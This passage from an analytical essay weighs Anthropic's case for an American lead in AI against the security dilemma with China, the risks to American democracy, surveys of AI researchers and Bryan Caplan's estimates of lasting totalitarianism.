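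Some of Anthropic's choices cost it money. Chhabra told senators that since September 2025 it had refused to serve any company worldwide whose majority owners are based in China or another restricted country. Amodei's January essay also names AI companies, including his own, among the possible threats to freedom.

When a claim rests on the company's word, its commercial interest is a reason to look for independent support, though that interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Such support may be hard to find because, according to Ding, many of the people best qualified to criticise the 2028 paper now work for Anthropic or hope to.

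The idea of a race for AI dominance was influential in Washington well before these essays. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that President Biden's restrictions on China's access to chips came partly from a belief that whoever built AGI first would gain irreversible dominance.

### The security dilemma

When one state arms to defend itself, its rivals can't be sure what it intends, so they arm too, and everyone may end up less safe. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Amodei wants democracies to outmatch autocracies militarily, deny them chips, and use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He means this as defence, but the Chinese Communist Party would almost certainly see it as a plan to end its rule.

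A Chinese minister and a state newspaper have shown signs of alarm. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of AI threats in which he described Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as turning points in cyberwarfare. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes the state-run Global Times calling Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony.

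Some engineers have similar fears. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over his own speciality within a year. He keeps working because he believes other companies would build the technology anyway, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu is only one engineer, but Anthropic makes the same argument about its own competitors.

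The dilemma is most dangerous when one side thinks it is running out of time to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders value their independence at 100 and the harm from a conflict at 30. They think they have a 60% chance of keeping their independence if they wait and an 80% chance if they strike first. Waiting is worth 60 and striking is worth 50 (80 minus 30), so they wait. If a growing American lead cuts their chance from waiting to 40%, waiting is worth only 40, so they strike.

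Anthropic thinks a large lead would deter aggression and give the United States leverage to secure China's cooperation. That could be true once the lead exists, but the danger in the example comes while the lead is still growing and the weaker side can still act. Today's lead is half a year, so the United States would have to pass through this period to reach a lead of 12 to 24 months.

How much China would threaten other countries if it led is a separate question from how it governs. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei worries about China because it is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state. Those facts concern how Beijing treats its own people. A state that is brutal at home can still be cautious abroad, and in Gunitsky's reading, China has so far mostly preferred business deals to promoting its type of regime.

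### An American lead and American democracy

A United States lead in AI protects democracy only while the United States is a democracy, and V-Dem's experts recorded a steep decline in democracy there in 2025. Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI second among the actors he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies and other autocracies with large data centres. He worries about democracies because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that depend on soldiers and officials refusing unlawful orders.

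In June he proposed several protections:

- Courts or a legal review panel could switch off autonomous weapons, or the weapons themselves could answer to such oversight.
- Neither the military nor the police could use fully autonomous weapons inside the country.
- The government could no longer buy people's data from companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing action by the government would have access to AI as good as the government's.

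These measures would help against a government that obeyed the courts. But Congress and the president would have to enact most of them, and a president who wanted to use AI to stay in power would have strong reason to refuse. AI companies can also set their own limits, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows that a government can punish them for it. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy in the United States even if the company keeps to its rules. Claude runs in classified networks through the data company Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants.

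A bigger lead makes this risk worse. If the United States became an autocracy while it was two years ahead of everyone, its new rulers would be safe from the foreign pressure that has helped end other dictatorships. As a partial answer, Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips, defend one another and require safeguards of each member. The coalition would spread the risk if several members could build frontier models, but in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, every frontier lab is American.

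### Whether open societies can govern AI

Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, sees a different weakness in democracies. By "rule" he means control, and he thinks no American institution has the authority to restrain AI. In his account, scientists and the Pope issue warnings, legislators move too slowly, the president dismisses the danger as a hoax, and people suspect that executives who ask for regulation want to shut out competitors. At best, he expects the companies to agree to slow down, whereas he thinks the Party in China can simply impose its will.

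If Gardels is right, Amodei is wrong to assume that Chinese projects will run risks that American companies avoid. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either of them. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. But Gardels is talking about what the Party could order, not what labs have done voluntarily.

The Party also wants to control different things. Chen's list of threats includes political rumours, cyberattacks, espionage and leaks. Gardels notes that official propaganda calls Western warnings about losing control of AI "fear-mongering". A government can jail people who spread rumours with AI, but coercion is of little use against a system that its own engineers don't understand. The Party's authority would help most when the solution was already known, for example if an unsafe data centre had to be closed.

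Gardels's argument still matters for world power. If an accident convinced people that only a strong state can keep AI safe, autocracy might gain admirers even if autocratic countries didn't have the best models, much as fascism gained admirers during the Depression.

### What surveys can add

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Asked how much concern various developments deserved over the next 30 years, 73% of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 86% said the same of deepfakes and other false information.

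The question was about rulers controlling their own populations, so the answers don't show whether respondents expect power to shift between countries or autocracy to last. Respondents also rated their concern rather than the probability, and someone who gives an outcome a 2% chance can call it extremely concerning without contradicting themselves. AI researchers have no special knowledge of coups, successions or revolts.

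Even on their own subject, the AI researchers surveyed gave answers that depended heavily on the wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before. Their answers would probably be even less stable on the survival of regimes, which is outside their expertise.

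### Published probabilities

Few people have published a probability for lasting totalitarianism. Bryan Caplan did so in his 2008 chapter, where he estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He also said how the figure would change under different conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
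| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to choose | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

If the world could only keep its present number of countries or unite into one, Caplan's overall estimate of 5% would imply about a 20% chance that it unites (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8 ≈ 0.05). Someone who found his estimate too high or too low would probably disagree with him mostly about how likely world government is, and much less about how stable totalitarian rule is.

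His estimate covers a much narrower outcome than the one Anthropic fears. A China that stayed autocratic for five centuries alongside free countries wouldn't count, nor would a world divided between several dictatorships. It also covers a thousand years. If the 5% were spread evenly over that period, the chance of such a government emerging in the next century would be about 0.5%. Someone who expects transformative AI soon would put much more of the risk in the next few decades.

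Caplan describes the figure as a guess, and there is no good way to check it. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, but no totalitarian government has ever ruled the world or lasted a thousand years. Nobody will be able to score the forecast for centuries, so Caplan can't learn from his mistakes as a weather forecaster can. The estimate also predates today's AI, so it doesn't reflect what these systems can do.
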